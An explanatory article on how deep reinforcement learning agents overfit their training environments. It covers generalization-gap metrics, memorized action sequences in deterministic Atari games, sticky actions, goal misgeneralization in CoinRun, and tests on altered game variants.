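# Overfitting of deep reinforcement learning agents to their training environments

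## What overfitting means for a reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. In general, a model overfits when it does well on the data it learned from but badly on new data of the same kind. An agent learns from environments, such as game levels, mazes, or a simulated robot with a ball to throw. It overfits when it plays its practice levels almost perfectly but fails on another level of the same game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that master ten levels of a video game but often fail badly on the eleventh, which people can handle easily.

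The most common benchmarks hid this problem because researchers usually tested agents in the same environments where they had trained them. Studies that use separate training and test environments have used varying terms. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) brought these terms into one vocabulary, and most of the definitions below follow it.

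### The learning loop

At each step, an agent receives an observation from its environment (such as the pixels on a screen), picks an action (such as a joystick move), and receives a numerical reward and the next observation. One play from start to end is an episode, and the return is the sum of its rewards. The agent is trained to achieve a high average return. Many algorithms give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is just below 1.

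The policy, written π, maps what the agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. The value function is the agent's estimate of future return from a given state. The Q-function is its estimate of future return from that state if it takes a given action first. An actor-critic agent learns a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic) together.

Three algorithms recur in the experiments. DQN (Deep Q-Network) trains a neural network to estimate the Q-function and takes the action with the highest estimate. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) adjusts the policy directly. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, 2018) summarizes PPO as a method that limits how far the policy may change at each update and goes over each batch of experience several times. A3C is an actor-critic method that runs many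 workers in parallel, each playing its own copy of the game and sending its updates to one shared network.

### A family of levels

The standard mathematical model of a single environment, such as one maze, is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. To study new mazes, we need a model of the whole family of mazes. Kirk and colleagues use the *contextual* Markov decision process for this.

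A contextual Markov decision process adds one variable, the context *c*. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021), every state has two parts, *s = (c, s′)*. The part *s′* changes as the agent acts, while *c* stays constant until the episode ends. In a procedurally generated game, where a program makes the levels, *c* is the random seed that determines the level. In a robot simulator, it might be a list of physical constants. A distribution *p(c)* gives the probability of each context, and each fixed value of *c* gives one ordinary level. *Before We Adapt* (2026) notes that most work on zero-shot generalization in reinforcement learning still models the problem this way.

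The experimenter draws a finite sample of contexts, lets the agent learn on those training levels only, and then measures its return on held-out levels. The test is zero-shot if the agent does no further learning there. (The phrase has a second use. In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) the environment's rules stay the same and the agent meets new reward functions.)

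In some families of levels, no single policy performs well across all the levels. Biedenkapp (2026) gives a simple example in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, with two contexts, 0 and 1, and two actions, 0 and 1. The reward is 1 if the action differs from the context and 0 if they match. An agent that sees the same state in both contexts can only guess, so its failure has nothing to do with memorization. For this reason, Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that at least one policy is optimal on every level in the family. This assumption is reasonable in a maze game if the agent can see the walls, because the image then contains what the agent needs even though the seed is hidden.

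### Measuring the gap

The generalization gap is the mean return on training levels minus the mean return on held-out levels. With *N* training levels and *M* held-out ones, and with *R(π, c)* for the average return of policy π on level *c*:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\pi, c_i^{\text{train}}) \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} R(\pi, c_j^{\text{test}})$$

If the training and test levels are identical, the formula gives zero whatever the agent has learned, so the older practice of testing agents on their training environment could not reveal a gap.

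Suppose two agents train on five mazes whose shortest routes are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 steps long. Reaching the exit earns 20 points, each step subtracts 1, and the episode stops after 20 steps. The first agent has memorized the route through each maze. It looks at the picture once, finds the matching route and follows it. The second agent reads the walls and works out a route. Both take the shortest route every time, so both score 16, 15, 14, 13 and 12, an average of 14. Their training scores can't show which agent memorized the routes.

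Both agents then enter a sixth maze, whose shortest route is 6 steps. The second agent scores 14 again. The first agent follows its stored route for the old maze that looks most similar, hits a wall on the third move and keeps pushing against it until time runs out, scoring −20. A third agent, which moves at random, almost never finds the exit of any maze in time.

| Agent | Mean return, five training mazes | Return, sixth maze | Gap |
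|---|---|---|---|
| Stored routes | 14 | −20 | 34 |
| Reads the walls | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Moves at random | −18 | −18 | 0 |

(One held-out maze is far too few for a real test, of course. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau use 100 test seeds.)

The bottom two rows have the same gap, but one of the agents is useless. Jiang and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues both make this point about random policies, and it is why a paper has to report the training and test returns as well as the difference between them. It also helps to report the random agent's return, called the random floor. The gap can mislead in less extreme cases too. An agent that scores 4 in training and 3 on new mazes has a gap of 1, while an agent that scores 14 and 9 has a gap of 5 but is a much better player. A method can also shrink the gap just by making the agent worse on the training levels.

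Kirk and colleagues say that someone who must deploy an agent in a new place may prefer one with a smaller gap, even if its test return is somewhat lower, because its behavior in training is a better guide to its behavior after deployment. But they advise judging methods first by test return on a well-described problem, with the gap as a supplement. That seems right, because the gap helps diagnose why test return is low but is a poor target for optimization.

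### Three different failures

People use "overfitting" for at least three things an agent can do wrong, and a test that catches one can miss another.

The crudest form of overfitting is memorizing a sequence of actions. If a game always starts in the same state and contains no randomness, a fixed list of moves produces the same score every time, and the agent never has to look at the screen. Some agents have reached very high Atari scores this way. But if an agent following a memorized route through a maze is delayed by a single step, it makes every later move in the wrong cell. Researchers can therefore expose these open-loop action sequences by adding a little randomness, for instance with sticky actions, where the environment sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one.

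Memorized responses to recognized levels are more robust. Suppose the agent has learned the right move in every cell of each of the five mazes. If it is pushed off course, it can recover because it responds to its current position, but it still hasn't learned anything that helps in the sixth maze. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) found that such agents kept high scores on their training levels under sticky actions and random starting positions but did badly on held-out levels. The paper recommends using separate test levels even in games that are already random.

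*How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) links what it calls instance-overfitting to the mutual information between the level's identity and the network's internal representation, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. *DRED* (2024) estimates this quantity by fitting a linear classifier to predict the level from the output of the agent's second-to-last layer. The 2023 paper proves that the mutual information is an upper bound on the information about the level in the policy, so a high value shows only that the agent could be acting on the level's identity. The value can also be high because the agent represents the walls it sees, which differ between levels.

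The last failure is relying on a cue that happens to work in training. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that link reward to visual features that have no bearing on how the game works. If a background happened to appear in the training levels wherever jumping led to reward, the agent may learn to jump when it sees that background. In new levels, the background no longer coincides with reward for jumping, and the agent's return drops.

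But some cues hold in every level that the generator can make, so testing on held-out levels can't show whether an agent relies on them. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left and the coin lies at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that learned this game competently and were then tested on levels with the coin somewhere else. They generally ran past it to the end of the level. They could still dodge enemies and jump gaps, but "go right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward throughout training, so nothing in the training levels separated the two goals. The coin did affect their behavior somewhat, since they missed it less often than the experimenters calculated an agent ignoring it would.

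In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to find coins placed anywhere. Whether the original failure counts as overfitting is debatable, since the gap on ordinary held-out levels may be zero. It is not memorization, which means success that depends on details of particular training levels, as with the stored sequence and the recognized level.

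### New levels and new rules

The coin experiment changed the distribution of levels between training and testing, so its results mean something different from those of a test on new levels from the same generator. When training and held-out levels come from one distribution, as in the main CoinRun experiments of Cobbe and colleagues, the training levels are a random sample, and a large gap between training and held-out scores measures overfitting to that sample. When the test changes the game's rules, its colors or the strength of gravity, a low score reflects both overfitting and the agent's lack of training under the new conditions.

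Kirk and colleagues sort the possible changes by whether they affect the starting state (which includes the layout), the dynamics, the observation or the reward. Of the 55 environments they list, 42 vary the state and only 19 vary the dynamics, mostly because it is easier to rearrange or recolor objects than to build a simulator with adjustable physics.

They also grade how far a test departs from training. Suppose a robot trains with friction from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. A test at friction 0.5 and gravity 1 is interpolation. A test with both at 0.5 combines values the robot has seen only separately. A test at friction 1.1 and gravity 1.5 is extrapolation. The survey argues that we have no reason to expect a standard method to succeed at extrapolation unless it has some prior knowledge built in or some way to adapt during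 the episode. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) keeps this division, with separate sets of contexts for training, interpolation and extrapolation. In 2026, Biedenkapp still describes agents as typically unable to transfer to settings even slightly different from their training environment.

If a random level generator uses a single seed to set the layout, enemies and background together, the experimenter can vary little besides the number of training levels. When the agent performs worse on new levels than on training levels, it is hard to tell which of these factors caused the gap. Kirk and colleagues prefer environments that generate some parts at random and let the experimenter control the rest.

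### Why the comparison with supervised learning only goes so far

Much of this vocabulary comes from supervised learning, where a model learns from a fixed set of labeled examples, such as photographs tagged with the name of the object they show. The model's guess about one photograph has no effect on which one comes next. A reinforcement learning agent, however, collects its own data. Its policy determines which rooms of the maze it enters, so an agent that finds a good route early may see little else. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues point out that this blurs the distinction between overfitting and underfitting. An agent that has specialized in one part of the state space does badly in unfamiliar states, which looks like overfitting. But poor exploration can also leave the agent with a mediocre strategy on its own training levels, which looks like underfitting.

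In older reinforcement learning research, "generalization" meant coping with new states inside a single environment. The formal setup often has no separate test stage, and the agent keeps learning and collecting reward in the same environment. Memorizing that environment is not a defect if the agent will never leave it.

For predicting how an agent will do on a new level, the number of training levels is closer to the true sample size than the number of steps. In the usual test on the Procgen games, an agent trains for 25 million steps on 200 levels, or about 125,000 steps per level. That is a lot of examples by the standards of supervised learning, and Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues asked whether observing so many states might make overfitting less of a worry. Their maze agents still overfitted. Successive frames of one maze share the same walls and exit, so the ten-thousandth visit to that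 maze adds very little information about another.

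## Atari scores from fixed starts and repeated action sequences

The Atari 2600 is a home video game console from the late 1970s. The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) lets a program play Atari 2600 games through an emulator, Stella. At each step the program receives the screen image and picks one of 18 joystick actions, and the points it scores become its reward. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues present ALE in *The Arcade Learning Environment* as a platform for evaluating general AI methods that are not built for any one game. Atari games later became the most common environments for testing reinforcement learning algorithms, according to *OCAtari* (2023).

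Researchers usually reported an agent's score on the game it had trained on, which is defensible. But in the early ALE, an agent could also overfit simply by memorizing a list of button presses.

### What a score on the training game was meant to show

The best-known Atari agent is DQN, which Mnih and colleagues published in 2015. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes how DQN was scored. Mnih and colleagues trained it on a game for a fixed period and evaluated the current policy at regular intervals. They then ran the best of these policies for a number of episodes with learning switched off. Many later papers copied this procedure, and 200 million frames, about 38 days of play at normal speed, became the standard amount of training.

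Researchers were testing the claim that a single learning algorithm could master dozens of games without help from a programmer who knew the rules. Nobody claimed that a network trained on Pong could play other games. On this view, each game is one test of the algorithm, and the trained network matters only as evidence of whether learning worked.

A held-out set can also consist of games instead of levels. The original ALE paper, *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), proposed tuning methods on a few training games and then testing them on unseen games, ideally only once. Its five training games were Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

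Another defence is that, as Zhang and colleagues note, researchers often set up reinforcement learning as continual learning, with no separate test stage. In line with this view, Machado and colleagues recommend dropping the evaluation stage and reporting the agent's average score over the last 100 episodes of training.

In Centipede, for example, they ran Sarsa(λ), an older algorithm that estimates the Q-function as a weighted sum of hand-designed image features. Its average score fell from about 15,600 points after 100 million frames to about 1,190 after 200 million. With DQN's original procedure, they would have reported a score close to the peak and left out the later drop.

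These arguments justify training and scoring an agent on one game if its score depends on how it responds to the screen. In the early ALE, an agent could earn its score without responding to the screen.

### Why the same moves always gave the same game

The Atari 2600 had no hardware source of randomness. *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) explains how programmers worked around this. Some games used a formula that produces a random-looking series of numbers from a starting value, or seed, stored in the cartridge. They drew a number on every frame, including on the title screen, so the point in the series where play began depended on how long the player waited before pressing start. Others used the player's moves as a source of randomness.

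Resetting the Atari emulator could leave small differences in timers and memory, so the developers of the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) added code to remove them and guarantee a single starting state. In almost every game, a program that repeated the same list of actions from that state therefore got the same screens and the same score each time.

### How the Brute finds a sequence

Some of the ALE's developers wrote an algorithm, the Brute, to exploit this. It stores everything it has tried in a tree that begins at the start of the game. Each node represents one exact history of actions and screens. Because the game is deterministic, the actions determine the screens, so a node amounts to a list of button presses. The Brute never uses the results at one node to predict the results at another, even if the two screens look almost identical.

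It works as follows:

1. Start at the root and, at each node, take the action with the highest stored value. Very occasionally, take a random action instead.
2. When the episode ends, add the new nodes to the tree along with the rewards received.
3. Go back from the last node to the root and update the value of each action on the path.
4. Reset the game and repeat.

The update in step 3 is

$$\hat q(h,a) = r(h,a) + \max_b \hat q(h',b)$$

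where *h* is the history so far, *a* is the action, *r(h, a)* is the reward it earned and *h′* is the history that results. An action the Brute has never tried has a value of minus infinity, so the maximum covers only the actions it knows about. (The full equation also averages over possible outcomes and discounts later rewards, but a deterministic game has only one outcome per action and the experiments used a discount factor of 1.)

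Suppose the first episode earns 40 points in its first 50 moves and 60 points after that. In the next episode, the Brute repeats the 50 moves and then takes a random action, which leads to 90 further points. It updates its tree, raising the value of the opening moves from 100 to 130, and follows the new path from then on. If the random action had led to only 20 points, it would have kept to the old path. The best known score therefore never falls, and one trial of an action is enough because the result will never change.

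The random actions have to be rare, or the Brute would seldom reach the end of a long sequence. In the experiments, their probability was 0.005/log(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of earlier visits to the node. This is about 0.7% at a new node and 0.07% after a thousand visits. Machado and colleagues think such a narrow search can work because most individual actions in Atari games have little effect, so it is better to improve one promising path than to explore every branch.

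Machado and colleagues recount that in a 2015 comparison by the ALE's creators, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. In their own later test, after 50 million frames on each of the five training games, the Brute scored about twice as high as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders but lower on the other three. On Freeway, the Brute scored 1.1 and DQN scored 32.2.

The two comparisons are hard to reconcile because they used different evaluation protocols. The later one averaged scores over episodes in which the Brute was still exploring. This probably lowered its scores, since a single random move can divert it from its best sequence.

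The Brute succeeded by replaying a list of actions, so a high score in the deterministic ALE was not enough to show that an agent responds to the screen. This does not mean that DQN had also memorized sequences.

### Random starts and random timing

Researchers responded by adding randomness to the games, and Hausknecht and Stone compared several ways of doing so. They used two agents made by neuroevolution, which improves neural networks by mutation and selection. One had evolved in fully deterministic games, and they already knew that it memorized action sequences. The other had evolved in games where each action had a 0.5% chance of being random, and it scored lower but tolerated disturbances better. Hausknecht and Stone tested both agents on 61 games to find a kind of randomness that would hurt the memorizing agent but not the other.

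The gentlest option is to change how an episode begins. With no-op starts, which Mnih and colleagues used to evaluate DQN, the agent does nothing for a random number of frames before it takes control. Hausknecht and Stone used a wait of 0 to 499 frames. This changed the memorizing agent's score in every game except Pitfall, where the agent scored zero either way. It also considerably lowered the scores of the agent that had evolved with random actions, so Hausknecht and Stone thought the method might be too harsh. That agent had never practised with random starts, which may partly explain the drop.

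No-op starts can expose an agent that has learned only one action sequence from one starting state. But they have no effect in Freeway, and everything after the start is still deterministic. The number of possible waits is also limited, so an algorithm that can practise from each one can store a separate sequence for it. Machado and colleagues say that methods like the Brute still perform well with no-op starts.

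For human starts, the experimenter records a person playing, picks some moments from the recording and has the agent take over from there. This tests the agent in much more varied situations than waiting at the start does. But the list of starting points is again finite, and the rest of the episode is still deterministic, so a Brute-like search can still work. The experimenter's choice of moments also affects the results. For example, a full game of Pong allows a score of 21, but an agent that takes over late in the game can't reach it.

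Other methods disturb the agent throughout the episode. The simplest replaces some of its actions with random ones. Hausknecht and Stone found that even a 0.5% rate drastically reduced the memorizing agent's scores. But a random action can also ruin a good player's game. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, and one wrong hop can send it over the edge.

Random frame skips vary how long each action lasts. Atari agents normally choose an action only every four or five frames, and the emulator repeats it in between. The software library OpenAI Gym made the number of frames random, so a memorized sequence fails because its timing is wrong. But the agent can't react to events while an action is being repeated, and every new action still takes effect immediately. The method also requires researchers to use frame skipping, and it makes the discounting of future rewards random unless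 they correct for it.

In Hausknecht and Stone's tests, the best option was to randomly repeat the agent's previous action. This hurt the memorizing agent as much as random actions did but had very little effect on the more robust agent. They evaluated each setting once across the 61 games, and the more robust agent had evolved with a related kind of noise, so this evidence is limited. However, a larger experiment with different algorithms supported the same conclusion.

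### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues turned random repetition into a standard feature of the ALE under the name sticky actions. If the agent chooses action *a* at time *t*, the emulator carries out

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

Here *A*<sub>t−1</sub> is the action the emulator carried out one frame earlier, and the stickiness ς is usually 0.25. If the agent keeps selecting the same new action, the chance that the old one continues for exactly *k* more frames is ς<sup>k</sup>(1 − ς). (The paper's formula has ς and 1 − ς swapped.) At ς = 0.25, the new action takes effect immediately 75% of the time and one frame late about 19% of the time, and the average delay is a third of a frame.

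An agent that reacts to what is on the screen can easily cope with delays this short. In the experiments, it chose an action every five frames, and the chance that a new action failed to start during all five was 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. In Q\*bert, the agent can also release the joystick just before landing at the edge, and the old move probably won't continue long enough to carry it off. With a fixed random delay, it would have to wait until the delay ended.

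A stored sequence cannot recover this way. If it changes action 20 times, the chance that every change happens on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. After a delay, the Brute may be in a history it has never seen and has no stored values for. It can record the different outcomes of an action and their frequencies, but the tree branches so much that the Brute rarely returns to any node far from the root.

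Machado and colleagues trained the Brute, Sarsa(λ) and DQN for 50 million frames per game, with and without sticky actions. The table gives the average score over the last 100 episodes.

| Game | Brute, no sticky actions | Brute, sticky | Sarsa(λ), no sticky actions | Sarsa(λ), sticky | DQN, no sticky actions | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
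| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost between 62% and 100% of its score in every game, including the two where it had been far ahead. DQN never lost more than 11%, and its scores in Seaquest and Space Invaders rose slightly. Sarsa(λ) lost between 10% and 19% in four of the five games. These losses are much smaller than the Brute's, but they are still significant because the method is not supposed to hurt agents that don't rely on memorized action sequences.

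Each algorithm was both trained and tested with sticky actions, so the results show that DQN can learn in a slightly random game. They don't show whether a DQN agent trained in the deterministic game would keep its score when tested with sticky actions. Hausknecht and Stone did test finished agents this way, but their agents came from neuroevolution.

Sticky actions expose policies that depend on exact timing. They have no effect on a policy that holds down one button for the whole game, because repeating its last action changes nothing. An agent that has learned a good response to every screen it is likely to see in one game will also perform well under sticky actions, even if it could not play a slightly different version. The maze agents of Zhang and colleagues performed well in this way.

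### The case against testing on the training environment

Researchers worried about this style of evaluation before deep reinforcement learning was applied to Atari. In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011) define evaluation overfitting as doing well in an experiment without doing well across the conditions the experiment is meant to represent. They were mainly concerned about algorithm designers, who can try as many learning rates and state representations as they like in a simulator and so build more and more knowledge of the test into the algorithm. In the extreme case, a designer could program in the best policy for Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill, and beat every algorithm that actually learns.

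They proposed drawing the environments at random from a distribution. Designers may know the distribution and practise on as many samples as they want, but the final test uses new samples. In one example, an agent must keep a helicopter hovering in wind whose speed changes from trial to trial. For competitions, they suggested a stricter version in which a neutral third party keeps the distribution secret and gives designers only a fixed set of practice environments.

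Their own experiment shows what testing in a single environment can miss. They studied tile coding, which divides the range of each measurement (such as a car's position) into tiles and learns a value for each tile. The standard method requires the range in advance. A modified version stretches its tiles whenever a value falls outside the current range.

With only one environment, a researcher can look up the range, so the modification seems pointless. Whiteson and colleagues made random variants of three classic problems, with ranges that differed widely between variants. They tuned each method on 25 variants and tested it on 100 others. The stretching version clearly beat a standard version whose fixed range had to cover every variant, and it roughly matched one that received the correct range each time. They acknowledge that they built the test to favor the stretching version, but their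 point was that a test on one environment could not have revealed its advantage.

They did not worry much about agents memorizing their training data. They reasoned that a simulator can produce unlimited fresh data, so an experimenter can always evaluate an agent on data it hasn't seen. This assumes that new episodes differ from the training episodes, but in the deterministic ALE, an agent that repeats its actions from a training episode gets exactly the same episode again.

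Cobbe and colleagues made the best-known version of this criticism in 2018, when OpenAI released CoinRun. They wrote that researchers knew agents overfit but still benchmarked them on their training environments, which they said was "like testing on your training set in supervised learning". The comparison is fair when someone uses an Atari score as evidence that an agent has learned to play in general, but less fair when the claim is only that an algorithm can learn many games, because the held-out test for that claim is whether it can learn other games.

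### Overfitted agents and overfitted algorithms

Besides an agent overfitting the game it trains on, a researcher can overfit a benchmark by adjusting an algorithm until it does well on the benchmark's games but learns poorly on others. Either problem can occur without the other, and they need different tests.

Suppose a researcher tries 200 learning rates on Breakout and publishes the best result. The agent may well have learned to respond to the ball and play properly, so testing it with sticky actions would not reveal a problem. Overfitting of the learning rate to Breakout would show up only when someone used the same rate to train a new agent on another game.

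The Brute works across many games, but each action sequence it finds is fragile. It has only two settings, needs no knowledge of any particular game, and did well on most of the 55 games in the 2015 comparison. Testing it on held-out games does not reveal this fragility because all the games share the determinism it exploits.

Researchers did not consistently guard against overfitted algorithms. Machado and colleagues found that some chose their settings using the whole collection of games, and some chose different settings for each game. They recommended returning to a split between training games and test games, since a method can overfit to a collection of only 60 games.

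A split between games does not test whether an agent can handle a new level or a changed rule, and the ALE offered few ways to test this. Applying the proposal of Whiteson and colleagues to Space Invaders would require many versions of the game. The 2017 release of the ALE provided some of this variety by letting agents use the alternative modes and difficulty settings that came with many of the original games.

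### Current practice

Sticky actions are now part of the usual Atari setup. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues trained agents for 200 million frames with a 25% chance of repeating the previous action, which they describe as common practice. A simple stored sequence of actions would do badly under those conditions.

Testing agents in their training environment has lasted longer. Blüml and colleagues write that traditional benchmarks still typically use identical environments for training and evaluation, and that researchers rarely check whether agents can apply what they learned to new situations. They were introducing a set of altered Atari games as an alternative, so their claim is better read as informed criticism than as a count of published papers. They also distinguish the goal of developing one algorithm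 that works on many tasks from that of training an agent that can handle variations of its own task. By 2020, agents had surpassed the human benchmark on all the Atari games. The standard Atari score can measure progress on the first goal, but it gives almost no information about the second.

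## Atari games with changed modes, colours and rules

Since 2017, agents have been able to use extra modes and difficulty settings in the ALE, which change a game only slightly, for instance by speeding up traffic or hiding targets. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) used these settings to test whether an agent that has mastered one version of a game can play another without further training.

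The ALE has 48 games with more than one version and 414 versions in all, so an average game has fewer than ten, far fewer than a level generator can produce. But the makers of the games chose these changes decades ago to entertain people. Farebrother and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a researcher who writes new variants might, even unintentionally, pick the ones on which agents do worst.

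### DQN on the cartridges' own variants

The experiments used four games and nine test variants. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and earns a point per crossing. One variant adds buses and more cars and makes everything faster. A second makes the same changes and also sends the chicken back to the start after a collision, instead of back one lane. In a third, some cars speed up and slow down. In Hero, the player searches a series of mazes for trapped miners, and the two variants start at later, harder levels. The Breakout variant hides the bricks until the ball hits one. In Space Invaders, one variant makes the shields slide from side to side, another does this and widens the player's ship, and a third hides the aliens until a shot hits them.

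Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN on the default version of each game for 50 million frames, with sticky actions, and then averaged its score on each variant over 100 episodes and five training runs. As baselines, the table also gives the score from repeating the single best action for the whole game and the score of a DQN agent trained on the variant itself for 50 million frames.

| Variant | DQN trained on the default version | Best single action | DQN trained on the variant |
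|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, faster traffic | 0.2 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Freeway, faster traffic, harsher collisions | 0.1 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Freeway, changing speeds | 15.8 | 7.5 | 29.9 |
| Hero, starting at level 5 | 82 | 76 | 1,425 |
| Hero, starting later still | 34 | 12 | 326 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43 | 2 | 68 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 259 | 193 | 754 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields, wider ship | 140 | 181 | 699 |
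| Space Invaders, hidden aliens | 179 | 175 | 518 |

On the default versions, the same agents scored 31.4 in Freeway, 9,034 in Hero, 72.5 in Breakout and 699 in Space Invaders. They lost most of that skill on the variants. In Freeway with faster traffic, the agent almost never got the chicken across, although a player who holds down one button gets it across five times. In two of the three Space Invaders variants, a trained network did little or no better than repeating a single action. Breakout was the exception, where the agent scored nearly two-thirds as much as one trained directly on the variant.

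The last column is supposed to show the score DQN could reach on each variant, but some of its values are too low. On the hardest Freeway variant, 50 million frames of direct training produced a score of zero, but an agent with a better starting point later reached 25.4.

Freeway also provides the clearest evidence of overfitting. Farebrother and colleagues saved the network every 500,000 frames and tested each copy on the variants. In both variants with faster traffic, the test score first rose with the training score, then fell as training went on. In the variant with changing speeds, it levelled off instead. The variants stay equally hard throughout training, so added difficulty can't explain the fall. The agent must have lost something useful while refining its play on the default version. The other games did not show this pattern as clearly.

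The Hero result is harder to interpret. The agent could complete the first two levels of the default game, and sometimes the third, but it played badly when it started at level 5. Level 5 introduces few new game mechanics, so Farebrother and colleagues suggest that the agent may be memorizing its paths through the early mazes. But an agent that has never got past level 4 may not be good enough for level 5.

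### Regularization and fine-tuning

Regularization is the usual remedy for overfitting in supervised learning. Farebrother and colleagues combined two forms, L2 regularization and dropout. L2 regularization favors small weights by adding λ‖θ‖² to the training loss, where θ is the network's weights and λ, here 10⁻⁴, sets the strength of the penalty. Dropout sets a random share of the network's units to zero during training, so that the network can't depend on a few of them. They used dropout rates of 5% in the convolutional layers, which process the image, and 10% in the layer after them.

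Regularization lowered the scores on the default versions, from 31.4 to 25.9 in Freeway and from 72.5 to 34.1 in Breakout. It raised scores on seven of the nine variants, though often by less than the variation between runs. The average rose from 259 to 456 in Space Invaders with moving shields, and from 15.8 to 20.6 in Freeway with changing speeds.

On the two Freeway variants with faster traffic, the regularized agent scored 5.8 and 4.4, which beat direct training on those variants. However, always repeating the single best action scores 5.0 and 4.2, so the agent may just have picked up a stronger habit of going up whatever the traffic does. Farebrother and colleagues noticed a related effect with heavy dropout. Scores flattened out, and they suspected that the network was favoring one action, or one sequence of actions, regardless of the screen. They also chose the strength of regularization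 partly by looking at scores on two of the Freeway test variants, which makes the Freeway results look better than a fresh test would.

The benefit was much larger when the agents could keep learning. Farebrother and colleagues fine-tuned the networks from the default games by training them for another 50 million frames on each variant. The regularized networks then beat networks trained from scratch on the variant for 50 million frames in eight of nine cases. They still won in six of nine when the networks trained from scratch got 100 million frames, equal to the fine-tuned networks' total experience. Without regularization, the fine-tuned networks won only four of the nine comparisons at equal total experience.

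In the variant of Hero that starts at level 5, a fine-tuned network scored 4,105 with regularization and 497 without it. A network trained from scratch scored 1,425 after 50 million frames and 5,027 after 100 million. So a network can fail completely on a variant at first and still contain features that make the variant quicker to learn.

In Freeway, some of the benefit again came from the agent's existing tendency to go up, which helped it find rewards much sooner. Rewards are so rare in the faster modes that an agent with a new network hardly ever finds one. When Farebrother and colleagues kept only the convolutional layers and reset the rest, the fine-tuned score in faster traffic dropped from 25.4 to 0.7. The later layers use image features to estimate each action's value, so the drop is consistent with the network having transferred a preference for an action more than better image features.

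### Variants made by researchers

Other researchers have written their own changes to the games. Kansky and colleagues altered Breakout in *Schema Networks* (2017), as did Gamrian and Goldberg in their own work. Witty and colleagues, in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), rebuilt Amidar, a game in which the player covers every path on a grid while avoiding enemies, so that they could adjust its parameters.

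Witty and colleagues also distinguish states that an agent reaches through its own play from states in which the experimenter places it. An agent can score well from the normal start and still fail in a legal position of the same game because its own policy never leads there. Changing a game's rules usually also puts the agent in situations it never met in training, so a low score alone isn't enough to tell whether the new rule or the unfamiliar situations caused the failure.

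HackAtari (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) is the largest collection of altered Atari games. The games' source code is proprietary, so HackAtari edits the console's memory while a game is running. In Freeway, for example, ten memory cells hold the colors of the cars, and setting them to zero at every step makes all the cars black. Other cells control the cars' speeds. The first release had 50 variants of 16 games, and the version that Blüml and colleagues used in 2025 had more than 224 variants of over 33 games.

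### Games made easier

Blüml and colleagues saw a weakness in earlier tests such as the faster Freeway traffic, because even a sensible agent may score lower on a harder variant. They therefore concentrated on simplifications, which they define as changes that leave people's scores the same or higher. In their variant of Kangaroo, nobody attacks the mother kangaroo as she climbs to her joey. In Frostbite, the ice floes the player must land on are lined up and stay still. Some other variants only change a color or shift the shields in Space Invaders by a few pixels.

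They tested six algorithms on 32 variants of 17 games. Four of them, DQN and its descendants C51, i-DQN and MDQN, learn a Q-function. The others were PPO and IMPALA, an actor-critic method that collects experience with many workers at once. Each agent had trained on the original game for 200 million frames with sticky actions. Most were public agents trained by other groups, so the results don't depend on how one laboratory trains its networks.

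To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues subtract the random floor. With *M* for an agent's score and *R* for the score of a random agent on the same version of the game, the change in performance is

$$\frac{(M_{\text{variant}} - R_{\text{variant}}) - (M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|}$$

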